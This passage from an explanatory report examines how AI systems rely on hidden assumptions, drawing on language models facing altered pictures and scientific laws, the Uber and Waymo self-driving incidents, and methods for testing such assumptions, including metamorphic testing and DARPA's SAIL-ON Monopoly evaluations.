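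Extended reasoning helped by about the same amount, raising accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points in the four models on which Alzahrani and colleagues tested it. Two labelled examples and a more explicit hint, that this animal had an unusual number of legs, raised an older model's accuracy much further. GPT-4.1 went from counting the legs of 9.5 per cent of altered animals correctly to 60.8 per cent. The same help raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 0.2 to 8.3 per cent, and some of its responses included doubts about whether the examples were labelled correctly.

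Another approach is to direct the model to the relevant part of the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. They also changed the attention scores inside 14 open models. A score z normally contributes exp(z) to the weight that a piece of the picture receives. Adding log α changes this to

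exp(z + log α) = α · exp(z)

so α = 3 triples that piece's contribution before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points. This gain is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers already knew where the altered part was and reported the best of 12 settings for each model. But the adjustment added no new information to the picture, so the models had evidently been making too little use of what they already had.

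Sun and colleagues found that closer views helped some models and hurt others. Cropping the picture raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and adding a magnified panel raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8 points, but both views lowered accuracy for most of the open models. The researchers chose the crops to show the altered part, so a model that had to find that part on its own could do worse.

Models with tools for cropping and zooming have to choose when to use them. The model o4-mini used them on only 29.7 per cent of the VLMBias questions. Its average accuracy was 51.6 per cent on those questions and 25.1 per cent overall. The difference may be partly because it used the tools on questions it was more likely to get right, but it also got many pictures wrong without using them.

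### Old rules in new words, altered rules and new games

Tests of games played through text can change the description, a familiar rule or the entire game. Tic-tac-toe shows why these are different tests.

In one game, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. In a square with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. A good move in one game is therefore a good move in the other.

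If a language model plays a game well in its ordinary version but not when the wording or layout is changed, it depends on the usual wording or layout. Playing both versions well rules out that dependence, but it doesn't show whether the model could give up a familiar rule, because both versions have the same rules.

Another version keeps the ordinary grid but makes three in a row lose. Nearly everything written about tic-tac-toe then favors the wrong moves, as training on Hex did for the networks moved to Misère Hex. This version can reveal a hidden assumption about the rules, but a low score doesn't prove one, because the altered game may simply be harder. It also matters whether the instructions state the new rule, since following a stated rule and discovering an unstated one are different skills.

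A wholly new game has no familiar version for a model to rely on. The model may fail because it explores badly, forgets what it has tried or plans poorly, even if it makes no mistaken assumption about the rules. A high score shows that it can learn something unfamiliar, but it might still overlook one changed rule in chess. Pictures of altered chessboards and five-legged pumas, like altered rules, change something familiar. So does Chess960, where the transformer trained only on chess kept making its usual opening moves.

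### Altered laws of science

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested language models in *SCIGAME*, a game of scientific discovery where the model has to work out the formula that connects some inputs to a result. In the original version, the formula is a real scientific law. In the altered version, the researchers changed the law, for instance by giving it a different exponent, but kept the same inputs, units and task description. The observations follow the altered law.

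They used 20 well-known laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. In one condition, the model received four preset observations and no list of possible formulas. An attempt counted as a strict success only if its predictions were accurate and its formula exactly matched the correct one.

| Relation | Original version: range across nine models | Altered version: range across nine models |
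|---|---|---|
| Well-known laws | 18.3–66.7% | 0% |
| Relations from 2026 papers | 12.5–20.8% | 5.6–11.1% |

All nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, failed to recover the exact formula of any altered well-known law in this condition. Astra recovered the original in 66.7 per cent of its attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting altered ones.

A model could also fail on the altered version because four observations aren't enough, even if it had completely given up the familiar law. As in the example with the numbers from 0 to 18, many formulas can fit a few observations equally well, and knowing the real law helps a model choose the right one only in the original version. The recent relations are a partial check on this explanation, since the models were unlikely to know either version. Success was low on both versions, and the gap between them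 was much smaller than for the well-known laws. But Zhao and colleagues altered the well-known laws and the recent relations in different ways, so the two rows are not directly comparable.

The strict standard also hides some partial success. The study gives each set of predictions a score

S = 1 / (1 + average error)

where an error of 1 equals the allowed tolerance for that prediction. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions that miss by exactly the tolerance on average score 0.5. Astra averaged 0.999 on the original well-known laws and 0.444 on the altered ones. Its predictions were therefore much worse on the altered laws, but they were not as hopeless as a success rate of zero suggests.

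Astra did better with more data. Given eight preset observations of altered relations from the 2026 papers, it predicted every hidden case within the tolerance in 65.3 per cent of attempts. When it had to choose its own experiments, it did so within eight steps in only 30.6 per cent of attempts. With enough steps, however, choosing its own experiments raised its rate of exact success on these relations from 9.7 to 16.7 per cent. On the altered well-known laws, the top model still reached only 1.7 per cent, or one success in 60 attempts.

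### Choosing between the old law and the new one

The strongest models did much better when Zhao and colleagues supplied both possible laws. The prompt combined them into one formula,

G(x; s) = (1 − s) · g(x) + s · g′(x)

where g is the original law, g′ is the altered one, and the model has to find whether s is 0 or 1. Suppose, for illustration, that g(x) = x² and g′(x) = x³. At x = 2 they predict 4 and 8, so a single observation of 8 settles the matter. An observation at x = 1 would be useless, because both laws predict 1.

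Given four observations of the altered well-known laws, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 96.7 per cent of attempts, GPT-5.5 in 95.0 per cent, Astra in 88.3 per cent and Qwen3.6 Plus in only 1.7 per cent. For recent relations, Astra could usually choose between the two laws after one experiment of its own. The strongest models can therefore reject a familiar law when the observations contradict it and they are given the alternative, but they have much more trouble finding an alternative on their own.

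The models' explanations can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra was tested on altered recent relations and chose its own experiments. It scored 0.815 out of 1 for its scientific explanations but only 0.060 for its predictions, and it found the exact formula in 1.4 per cent of attempts. Astra graded the explanations, including its own, so those scores are less reliable than the numerical ones.

### Games with no familiar version

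ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and manages the information the model receives during play. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so the foundation uses it to compare models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, meaning the text and other information available to it at each step. The 37-point gap on the same date must therefore come largely from the harness. A harness that manages earlier observations poorly can make a model look unable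 to learn a new game.

Both scores are strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules, and they weaken the case that its failures on altered scientific laws come from a general inability to adapt. However, a player can win a game with a rough understanding of its rules, whereas strict success in the scientific task requires the exact formula. The ARC-AGI-3 games are also not altered versions of well-known games, so they cannot show whether Astra would notice a change to a familiar game, such as an extra row on a chessboard.

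## What happened when such assumptions failed in self-driving cars?

A self-driving car has to predict what other road users will do next, and its predictions depend on assumptions about how people and vehicles normally move. Its sensors detect an object, its software classifies the object and predicts its path, and the car plans its own movements around that path. An error in one step can carry over into the next.

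In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious crashes, and manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These defect reports lead to recalls, which for self-driving cars are often just software updates.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

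Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of that type of object. It generally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. KPBS (2019) quoted an earlier NTSB report that said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report qualified this, explaining that the software could predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk, but only from their observed movement and only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

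Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. It takes at least two positions to work out which way something is moving, so each change removed the evidence that the woman was crossing the road:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
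| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Because the software never classified her as a pedestrian, its rule about pedestrians and crosswalks never applied. The assumption that an object's classification would stay stable apparently did more damage. Discarding the history once might do little harm, but the software did it repeatedly within a few seconds. The system also reported no fault during the trip, so the failure was silent.

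A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have left Uber's car just enough room to stop. In normal operation, the system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at about 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay before braking starts. Uber's car was about 50 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds, but by 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away, too close to stop.

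When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

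The design relied on an attentive operator to take over in an emergency, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

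Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training had covered jaywalking. The company therefore knew that people cross away from crosswalks, but it still built software that assumed they would not. The software assigned pedestrians outside a crosswalk no goal, such as crossing the road.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. When road tests resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators and travelled at no more than 25 mph.

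Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes fixed the original failure, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other situations, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

### The operational design domain

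A self-driving car's operational design domain is the written statement of the conditions in which it may drive. US federal policy introduced the term in 2016 and recommended that the statement cover speed, road types, geographic area and environmental conditions such as weather.

In Tempe, Uber allowed its system to drive only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways. Uber also ruled out driving in heavy rain, falling snow or accumulated snow, but allowed it at night. The software prevented anyone from switching the system on away from a mapped route, but operators had to observe the other limits themselves.

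The Tempe crash happened inside this domain, on a mapped route with a 45 mph speed limit and a dry, street-lit surface. A domain such as "urban roads in dry weather" includes roads where people cross away from crosswalks, whether or not the software can predict their movements. A car can therefore comply with every written limit and still encounter something it cannot handle. In Tempe, the assumption that failed was about how the software would interpret a person, while the domain's limits describe the setting.

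### A pickup towed at an angle

Waymo operates driverless taxis. On 11 December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix, Arizona, came up behind a tow truck that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight ahead in the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out into the Waymo car's lane, to the right, and the front left of the car hit it.

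The tow truck did not stop. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was injured.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the defect could cause the software to wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle was turned at a significant angle. The turned axle kept the vehicle at an angle to the one towing it instead of directly behind.

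The report gives no cause, so we can only infer the underlying assumption. The software may have assumed that a towed vehicle follows behind the vehicle pulling it, or that any vehicle moves in the direction it faces. The pickup would have broken both assumptions. The defect description fits the first better, because it mentions the pickup's angle and position but not that the pickup was facing backwards.

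Two collisions with the same truck are less of a coincidence than they seem, because two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake if they meet the truck in similar positions. Suppose that a human driver and a self-driving car each have a 1 in 100 chance of misjudging such a truck. If human drivers' mistakes were independent, two drivers in a row would both misjudge it only 1 time in 10,000. For two cars with the same software, the chance that both fail could be close to 1 in 100.

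Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and filed the recall on 16 February 2024. Waymo does not explain in the filing how the update changed the predictions.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

A car can also recognise a hazard and respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. The software had apparently treated slowing down as enough, although the report again gives no cause.

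On the same day, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. This made the cars less likely to reach a flood, but it did not teach them to stop at one. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

Freeway construction zones caused more persistent trouble. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction.

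According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. Moving away from a hazard is usually sensible, but it assumes that the space the car moves into is safer.

Waymo's update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company installed it between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

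The problem recurred after the fix when three Waymo taxis entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

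Later in November, Waymo recalled its driverless vehicles again because they could enter closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Similarly, after KataGo's developers trained it to resist one ring attack, new variants still worked. But Waymo has not published enough detail to show whether the November incidents had the same cause as those in May.

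A separate recall on the same day concerned people directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision after a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. The software may have assumed that an instruction no longer applied once the officer was out of sight, which would resemble the loss of tracking history in Tempe. The public account is too short to confirm this.

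### When a software update breaks an assumption

An assumption can fail even when the road has not changed. American drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, but Waymo's software included a feature that moved a car out of the way if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus.

These two behaviours worked together until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus was still stopped.

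The feature for clearing the way had evidently depended on the old prediction method not raising this false alarm. The update was a distribution shift for that feature, which then received different predictions in the same traffic. Tests of the feature with the old predictions could not have revealed the problem.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions. The updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

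Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses, though not always for the same reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The trade publication School Bus Fleet (2026) attributes it to an error in remote assistance, in which people help a car from a distance. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the software fix had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

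### The limits of incident reports

Companies rarely publish the design of their driving software, so outsiders often have to infer its assumptions from the events where they failed. The Tempe crash is unusually well documented because Uber gave investigators detailed data from the car. Manufacturers write the recall reports themselves, and Waymo often leaves the cause blank in its reports.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. It attributes them to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to the detection. These are very different failures, and the report does not specify how many collisions involved each.

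Most known cases were also discovered because someone was hurt, or because a car hit something or broke a traffic law. If a car wrongly predicts a truck's path but the truck turns away, the error may never appear in a public record. Companies can find some failures earlier, as when Waymo's own monitoring identified the first school-bus case before any citation. But outsiders cannot count cases that companies find but don't report.

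A few incidents cannot establish how safe a fleet is. The towed-truck recall covered 444 vehicles with the affected software, but only two are known to have hit a truck because of it. The construction-zone recall lists 13 entries into such zones but not how many zones Waymo's cars avoided, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

A fleet's total number of crashes can rise while its driving becomes safer, if it drives much farther. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Waymo claims that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in comparable conditions. A fleet could have a low average crash rate and still fail in every way described here, because situations such as a truck towed at an angle make up very little of the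 distance it drives.

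## How can controlled changes expose assumptions before deployment?

After the Tempe crash, Uber simulated the same scene with new software and found that the car braked in time. A similar simulation before the crash could have exposed the fault in the old software, but only if somebody had thought to test a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk and whose classification kept changing.

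Developers can search for such faults by listing the conditions that the system might depend on, changing them one at a time, measuring the effect, and checking whether the changed task is just harder.

### Listing what a system could depend on

The earlier cases suggest five places to look for hidden assumptions:

| Where to look | What to look for | Example | A change that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
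| Code | Fixed numbers and shortcuts | Stockfish's pruning assumes that some move is better than passing | Positions where passing would be best |
| Encoding | Things the system cannot represent | AlphaZero has no output for a longer knight jump | A new move for one piece |
| Training data | Features that never vary, or always vary together | CoinRun's coin is always at the far right | A coin somewhere else |
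| Links between components | What one component expects from another | Waymo's feature for clearing the way relied on the old prediction method | The same feature with the new predictions |
| Possible accidents | Conditions that prevent the accident | Uber's car needed a stable classification to track a pedestrian | A pedestrian whose classification keeps changing |

A program can do part of the search through the training data. If the developers log the position of every object, the program can flag each quantity that never changes and each pair of quantities that closely track each other. In Pong, it would have flagged the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. It would also flag many harmless regularities and miss anything the developers don't log, such as the background of a photograph.

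Hazard analysis, a standard practice in safety engineering, starts from a possible accident and works backwards. In Tempe, for example, it would lead from the collision to the wrong predictions of the woman's path, and from those to the discarded tracking history. Each step adds a condition to the list. People who work with the system every day, such as Uber's operators, can supply others.

It helps to write each entry as a claim that could turn out false, such as "the agent collects the coin wherever it is". The tester then knows what to change and what would count as a failure before seeing any results.

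### Measuring the effect of one change

Suppose an agent wins 80 of 100 original games and 62 of 100 games with one change. The drop is 18 percentage points, but another 200 games would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 6 to 30 points. The change almost certainly hurt the agent, but the size of the damage is very uncertain. Smaller effects need far more games. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 75 per cent, a tester would need about 1,100 games of each version.

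The lower score could still mean that the changed game is harder to win. To check this, the developers can train a new agent on the changed game from the start, with the same method and amount of training. Suppose it wins 81 of 100 games. The changed game is then evidently not much harder for an agent that has learned it, since the interval for the one-point difference from the original agent's 80 on the original game runs from −10 to +12. Comparing the two agents on the changed game is more informative, because both face the same difficulty. There the retrained agent leads by 19 points, with an interval from about 7 to 31.

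One retrained agent may be lucky or unlucky, so it is better to retrain several. If they all fail, the result is ambiguous. This happened in a version of Kangaroo without monkeys, where agents never discovered the goal. Testing human players can then provide a check, as in the HackAtari experiments. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of altered levels for the video game Angry Birds, also includes a test of human players to show that people can adapt to the changes.

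After 300 test runs without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a system with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of completing them all. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. This limit applies only to situations like those in the test.

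Testing many changes also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 12 harmless changes and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent. Repeating the flagged tests with new games removes most of the false alarms.

### Tests that do not need the right answer

Nobody knows the true value of most Go positions, so a tester usually cannot mark a program's forecast as right or wrong. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how a program's outputs should relate when the input changes. Rotating a Go board does not change who is winning. If T is the rotation, v the forecast and p the set of move probabilities, then a correct program satisfies

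v(T(x)) = v(x) and p(T(x)) = T(p(x))

for every position x. The forecast stays the same and the move probabilities rotate with the board. Other relations give only a direction. Adding a pedestrian to the road ahead, for example, should never make a self-driving car plan to go faster.

The tester can get the relation wrong. Mirroring a chess position from left to right leaves its value unchanged only if neither player can still castle, so a tester who forgot about castling would report faults that do not exist.

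A program can also satisfy a relation and still be wrong. In Nim, adding two equal heaps never changes the winner, because their binary digits cancel in the nim-sum. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of 2, and so do heaps of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6. A network that calls every position a win would pass this test. A Go program that misjudges a ring-shaped group may also misjudge the rotated ring in the same way.

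Paired counterfactual tests catch a model that always gives the same answer, because they change something that should change the answer. A pair might show a puma with four legs and the same puma with five. A model that always answers "four" is right on half of the pictures, but it scores zero if it only gets credit when both answers in a pair are right.

Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. Suppose the agent in the worked example plays each changed game from the same start and with the same random numbers as one of the original games. It wins both versions in 60 pairs, only the original in 20, only the changed one in 2, and neither in 18. The totals are still 80 and 62, but the interval for the drop narrows to about 10 to 26 points, because pairs with the same result in both versions no longer add noise. Pairing helps less with games than with pictures, since two games can develop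 very differently after the first few moves.

### Why GNOME keeps testers and builders apart

In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called SAIL-ON to develop and test systems that cope with unexpected changes. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) said that AI had succeeded in games with rigid rules, such as chess and Go, but struggled in the changing conditions that troops face.

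One of the programme's test environments is GNOME, a simulator for the board game Monopoly. Players move round a board of 40 spaces, buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them. A player who owns every property of one colour has a monopoly and can build houses and hotels there, which raises the rent steeply. The last player who is not bankrupt wins.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) explains why GNOME separates the people who design changes from those who build agents. A developer who knows that the test will include extra dice can, with no intent to cheat, make the number of dice adjustable, and the agent will pass without being any better at handling surprises. Choosing between two designs by their results on a known change has a similar effect. An article in The Conversation by one of GNOME's developers compares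 testing a system on changes its designers could not have foreseen to a randomised controlled trial in medicine. SAIL-ON therefore allowed each team to build agents or test environments, but not both.

In a GNOME evaluation, the agent plays a series of games. The early games follow the ordinary rules, and all the later ones include the same change. The agent's builders do not know what the change is or when it will arrive. The testers record the agent's win rate before the change, after it, and near the end of the series, since an agent may need several games to adjust. The testers' hidden collection contained about 45 to 50 changes.

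The separation still relies on some cooperation. Testers run each agent beforehand to check that it does not crash for technical reasons, and they trust its builders not to exploit technical cues. Otherwise, an agent might recognise an altered game from a cue such as an unfamiliar format in the simulator's messages, which would be a shortcut in the test itself.

### Changing the dice, colours and spaces

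Players normally roll two dice, but GNOME can raise the number to three, four or five. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of reaching Boardwalk, two spaces ahead, by rolling two ones. With three or more dice, this is impossible. Extra dice also make players less likely to land on several properties of the same colour in a row, so a monopoly earns less. According to Kejriwal and Thomas, owning all four railroads remains lucrative, and an adaptable agent could exploit that.

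Recolouring properties in Monopoly can change the game a great deal or not at all. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue properties, so a player needs both before building on either. If only Boardwalk becomes lime green, a colour found nowhere else on the board, each property forms a set by itself and its owner can build at once. If both become lime green, the game is unchanged except for the colour's name. The second edit is a good metamorphic test because an agent that plays differently afterwards must depend on that name.

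Another option gives every property outside one colour group the same colour, which leaves two possible monopolies instead of eight. In a public demonstration with pre-programmed agents, one player often ended up with Boardwalk and another with Park Place. Neither would sell, everyone kept collecting $200 per lap, and the game tended to go on forever. A tester who counted only wins and losses could miss this failure.

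GNOME can also stretch a space over several positions in a row. If each of the two tax spaces covers five positions, players may pay $200 several times in one lap and need to keep more cash. Stretching a property multiplies its expected rent, so it becomes worth buying even at a very high price.

### How agents coped with changed Monopoly

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report results from a SAIL-ON evaluation in which their own agent competed. An independent team ran the tests, each with 100 games against three fixed opponents. These are the percentages of games won:

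| Change | Difficulty | Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Values, such as rents | Easy | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| | Medium | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| | Hard | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Layout, such as the order of properties | Easy | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| | Medium | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| | Hard | 81.6 | 67.7 |
| New kinds of object or action | Easy | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| | Medium | 64.9 | 61.9 |
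| | Hard | 28.9 | 43.2 |

The agent's design may explain this pattern. It looks one step ahead and scores the result with a formula that adds up its assets, the rent it expects to gain or lose, and the value of completing a colour set. The agent updates the rents, dice probabilities and set sizes in the formula as it plays. It can therefore account for a new rent by changing a number, but the formula may have no term for a new kind of property or action. On the hardest changes of this sort, the agent won 28.9 per cent of its games, only slightly more than the 25 per cent that each of four equally strong players would average.

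That explanation is only a guess, because the testers kept the details of the changes secret, even from the agent's builders. The builders learned that some assumption had failed but not which one. They would need the testers to reveal at least some of the changes before they could fix the faulty assumption.

The testers' difficulty labels also predicted the results poorly. The agent won more games after the hard layout changes than after the easy ones, and medium changes to values raised its win rate to 94.4 per cent. Those changes may have hurt the fixed opponents' play more than the agent's. A win rate in a competitive game depends on how a change affects every player, so a steady win rate does not prove that the agent was unaffected.

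### Generating changes from an abstract model

Testers who write each change by hand tend to return to the same kinds of change. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) describes a program that generates changes from an abstract model of a game, and a person then filters them. The model is a file that lists the types of object, their properties, and the conditions and effects of each action or event. A model of Monopoly, for example, might include the rule that passing Go adds $200 to a player's cash. The program can alter the amount, add a condition or replace the effect without any built-in knowledge of Monopoly.

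The generator uses the framework in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023). The framework separates changes to how the world works from changes to how starting situations arise. Giving the knight in chess a longer jump is a change of the first kind. Moving the coin in CoinRun is the second kind, because it changes how the level generator places things but not the game's physics.

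In Bercasio and colleagues' procedure, a developer writes the model, generates at least 100 changes, and reads through the files to pick a promising one. The developer then programs it into the real game, tests an agent on it, and revises or discards it if it barely affects the agent's performance. This takes two to four hours per change, excluding the time spent writing the model.

They tested a reinforcement-learning agent that won 69.4 per cent of ordinary Monopoly games against three opponents. Paying players $1,000 for passing Go cut its win rate by about a fifth, to roughly 55 per cent, while charging them $500 raised it slightly. Allowing players to move only when the dice matched cut it by more than a quarter. When tenants paid rent only if the owner was in jail, the agent won fewer than 1 game in 1,000. (The paper calls its figures absolute win rates, but they must be relative changes,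 since one of them is a fall of 99.9 per cent.)

The jail result may not mean that the agent lost. Rent is the main cause of bankruptcy, so many of these games may never have ended, as in GNOME's demonstration. In the ordinary game, the four players' average wins add up to the 10,000 games in each tournament. Bercasio and colleagues give no such total for the changed versions.

They also tested an agent in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, where it won 99.1 per cent of ordinary games. Six changes to the game each cut its win rate to between 0 and 52.6 per cent. Several of these, such as losing health after every turn or sidestep, would make the game harder for anyone. A more interesting change swings the player an extra 15 degrees to the left after each turn. The agent normally turns 45 degrees at a time, so a left turn becomes 60 degrees and a right turn 30. A player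 who noticed this could face 12 directions instead of the usual 8, but the agent won none of these games. This looks like a hidden assumption about steering, though nobody trained a new agent or tested people on the changed game to confirm it.

Bercasio and colleagues keep a change only if it noticeably raises or lowers the agent's performance. That is reasonable for building a difficult test, but it would be a mistake for a developer measuring how fragile a system is, because dropping every change that the agent handles well makes the agent look worse than it is. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation* finds that the design of a stress test can change the conclusions about the same learning methods.

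### What SAIL-ON's evaluations found

SAIL-ON ran until 2023, with ten teams building agents and six building tests. According to Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, the tests covered Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, Doom, balancing a pole on a cart, and recognising images and activities. By the end, each agent had to face eight types of change in three different environments and in a separate military one. The programme illustrated the eight types with chess:

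| What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Other players | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Other players' actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | A capture also costs the capturing player a piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
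| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

A developer could use these types as a checklist when drawing up an inventory. They include changes that should make no difference, such as a slower opponent, and changes that require a new strategy.

The programme scored each new agent against a baseline agent with no special ability to handle change. One measure divides the new agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Another is the new agent's share of their combined performance after the change:

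share = new agent after / (new agent after + baseline after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80 per cent of games before the change and 40 per cent after it, while the new agent wins 60 per cent after it. The first measure is 60/80 = 0.75, and the share is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6. If a change makes the game harder for both agents, the first measure falls even when the new agent has adapted well. The share avoids that problem because it compares both agents on the changed game. But if both agents rely on the same hidden assumption and fail equally, the share is 0.5, the same as if neither had any trouble.

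Some agents coped without adapting, because their methods never depended on the detail that changed. Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent does not directly need to detect a change accurately to perform well, and that identifying the kind of change did not help agents adapt much. In Angry Birds, people still handled the changes better than the agents.

The teams also found no reliable way to predict how difficult a change would be, which fits the uneven Monopoly results. Testers therefore cannot safely skip a change just because it looks trivial. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the changes secret makes the programme's results hard for outside reviewers to verify, but they consider the secrecy essential.

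### When two changes interact

Changing one thing at a time shows which change caused a failure, but an agent may handle two changes separately and fail when they occur together. Testing 12 listed assumptions one at a time takes 12 tests, while testing every pair takes 66 (12 × 11 / 2) and testing every group of three takes 220.

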